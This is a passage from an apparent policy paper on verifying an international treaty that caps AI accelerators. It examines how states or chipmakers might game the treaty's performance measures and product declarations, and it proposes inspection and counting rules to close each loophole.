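An owner could show an unusually slow accelerator at an exhibition. The owner would not have to tamper with it, since Sinha and colleagues found units up to 1.5 times slower than the median. If the parties relied on benchmarks, the slow unit's performance could become the reference for a whole type.

An owner might also choose a convenient old type for comparison, as the Soviet Union did with the SS-13. Clause 3 makes this harder because the new die would have to match the old one in process, area and peak rates. But the owner could still do it if the old die's data were unreliable.

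Inspectors should therefore choose the samples themselves and record the fastest result as a check on the calculated peak. A random sample of 30 accelerators has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one from the fastest tenth, but the owner would have to take all 30 out of service. For old types, the parties could refuse any comparison with a die that nobody can supply for testing. A state that had honestly scrapped its old chips would then lose them as a baseline.

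#### Improving an unlisted parameter

Makers can improve features that the treaty does not measure. For example, Nvidia doubled the B300's rate for a calculation used in attention, the step in which a language model calculates how relevant each earlier word is to the next one. Nvidia says this makes attention up to twice as fast as on Blackwell. The rate is not part of TPP or any other value in clause 2, so if Nvidia had made only this change, the B300 would still have counted as a B200.

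The commission could run a small set of AI programs on every new product and look for gains that the declared values do not explain. If a product ran one of these programs 25 percent faster than expected, the commission would investigate and perhaps add a parameter. Software updates would cause false alarms, so inspectors would have to test the old and new products with equally mature software, which they might have to wait months for.

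States have changed a shared performance measure before. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed in December 2005 to replace its formula for computer performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) put the new formula into American rules the following April. That was quick, but the United States had used the old formula since 1991, even though computers had changed enormously in that time. Changing a formula is also harder under a cap, because it immediately changes how much each state is counted as owning. The parties might accept a correction more easily if it applied only to future products, but the state with the undervalued chips would then keep its advantage until it replaced them.

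#### Declaring paper products before signature

A state that expects a treaty could declare accelerators that exist only as plans or as a few handmade samples. Their high specifications would become baselines, and the real products would later count as old types. The state would gain most from this if negotiators added a quota on new types, but even without one it could avoid some exhibitions and notices.

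Announced specifications are unreliable even when nobody intends to deceive. For example, the memory in Huawei's Atlas 350 card is slower than announced. The parties should therefore recognize an existing type only if at least 1,000 packages were in service on a fixed date and inspectors had measured some of them.

The cut-off date should already have passed when the parties agree on it. SALT II's cut-off was about seven weeks before the signing, which left little time to test another missile. If the parties announced a future date, makers would rush to build 1,000 units of every design before then. However, a past date would treat honest companies arbitrarily. A cut-off in the fall of 2026, for instance, could have put Nvidia's Rubin on either side depending on the month, although Nvidia clearly had not designed it to exploit a treaty.

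#### Splitting one product into many

A maker could declare dozens of variants that differ by just over 10 percent in memory or link speed. Inspectors would have to test each one, and a state could hide a misdeclared product among them. Honest makers also produce a fair number of variants. If the H20's reduced computing rate is permanent, the nine GH100 products would form one type with seven entries under clause 4.

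The parties could allow ten entries per type and count any further product at the value of the highest entry. Ten entries are enough for a family like the GH100's, but the rule would penalize a company that found a use for partly defective dies after its entries had run out. The company would have to throw those dies away or sell them in products that use up too much of its customers' allowance.

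Splitting the hardware itself is more dangerous. A state could build packages with 29 billion transistors, just below the limit in clause 7, and connect four of them on a circuit board. Together they would have 116 billion transistors, 45 percent more than an H100, but none would be presumed to be an undeclared accelerator.

The parties could close this gap by counting all packages on the same board together. They would then have to inspect boards with several ordinary processors, including those in many servers that have nothing to do with AI. They could exclude boards whose packages exchange data slowly, but this would add another threshold that designers could stay just below.
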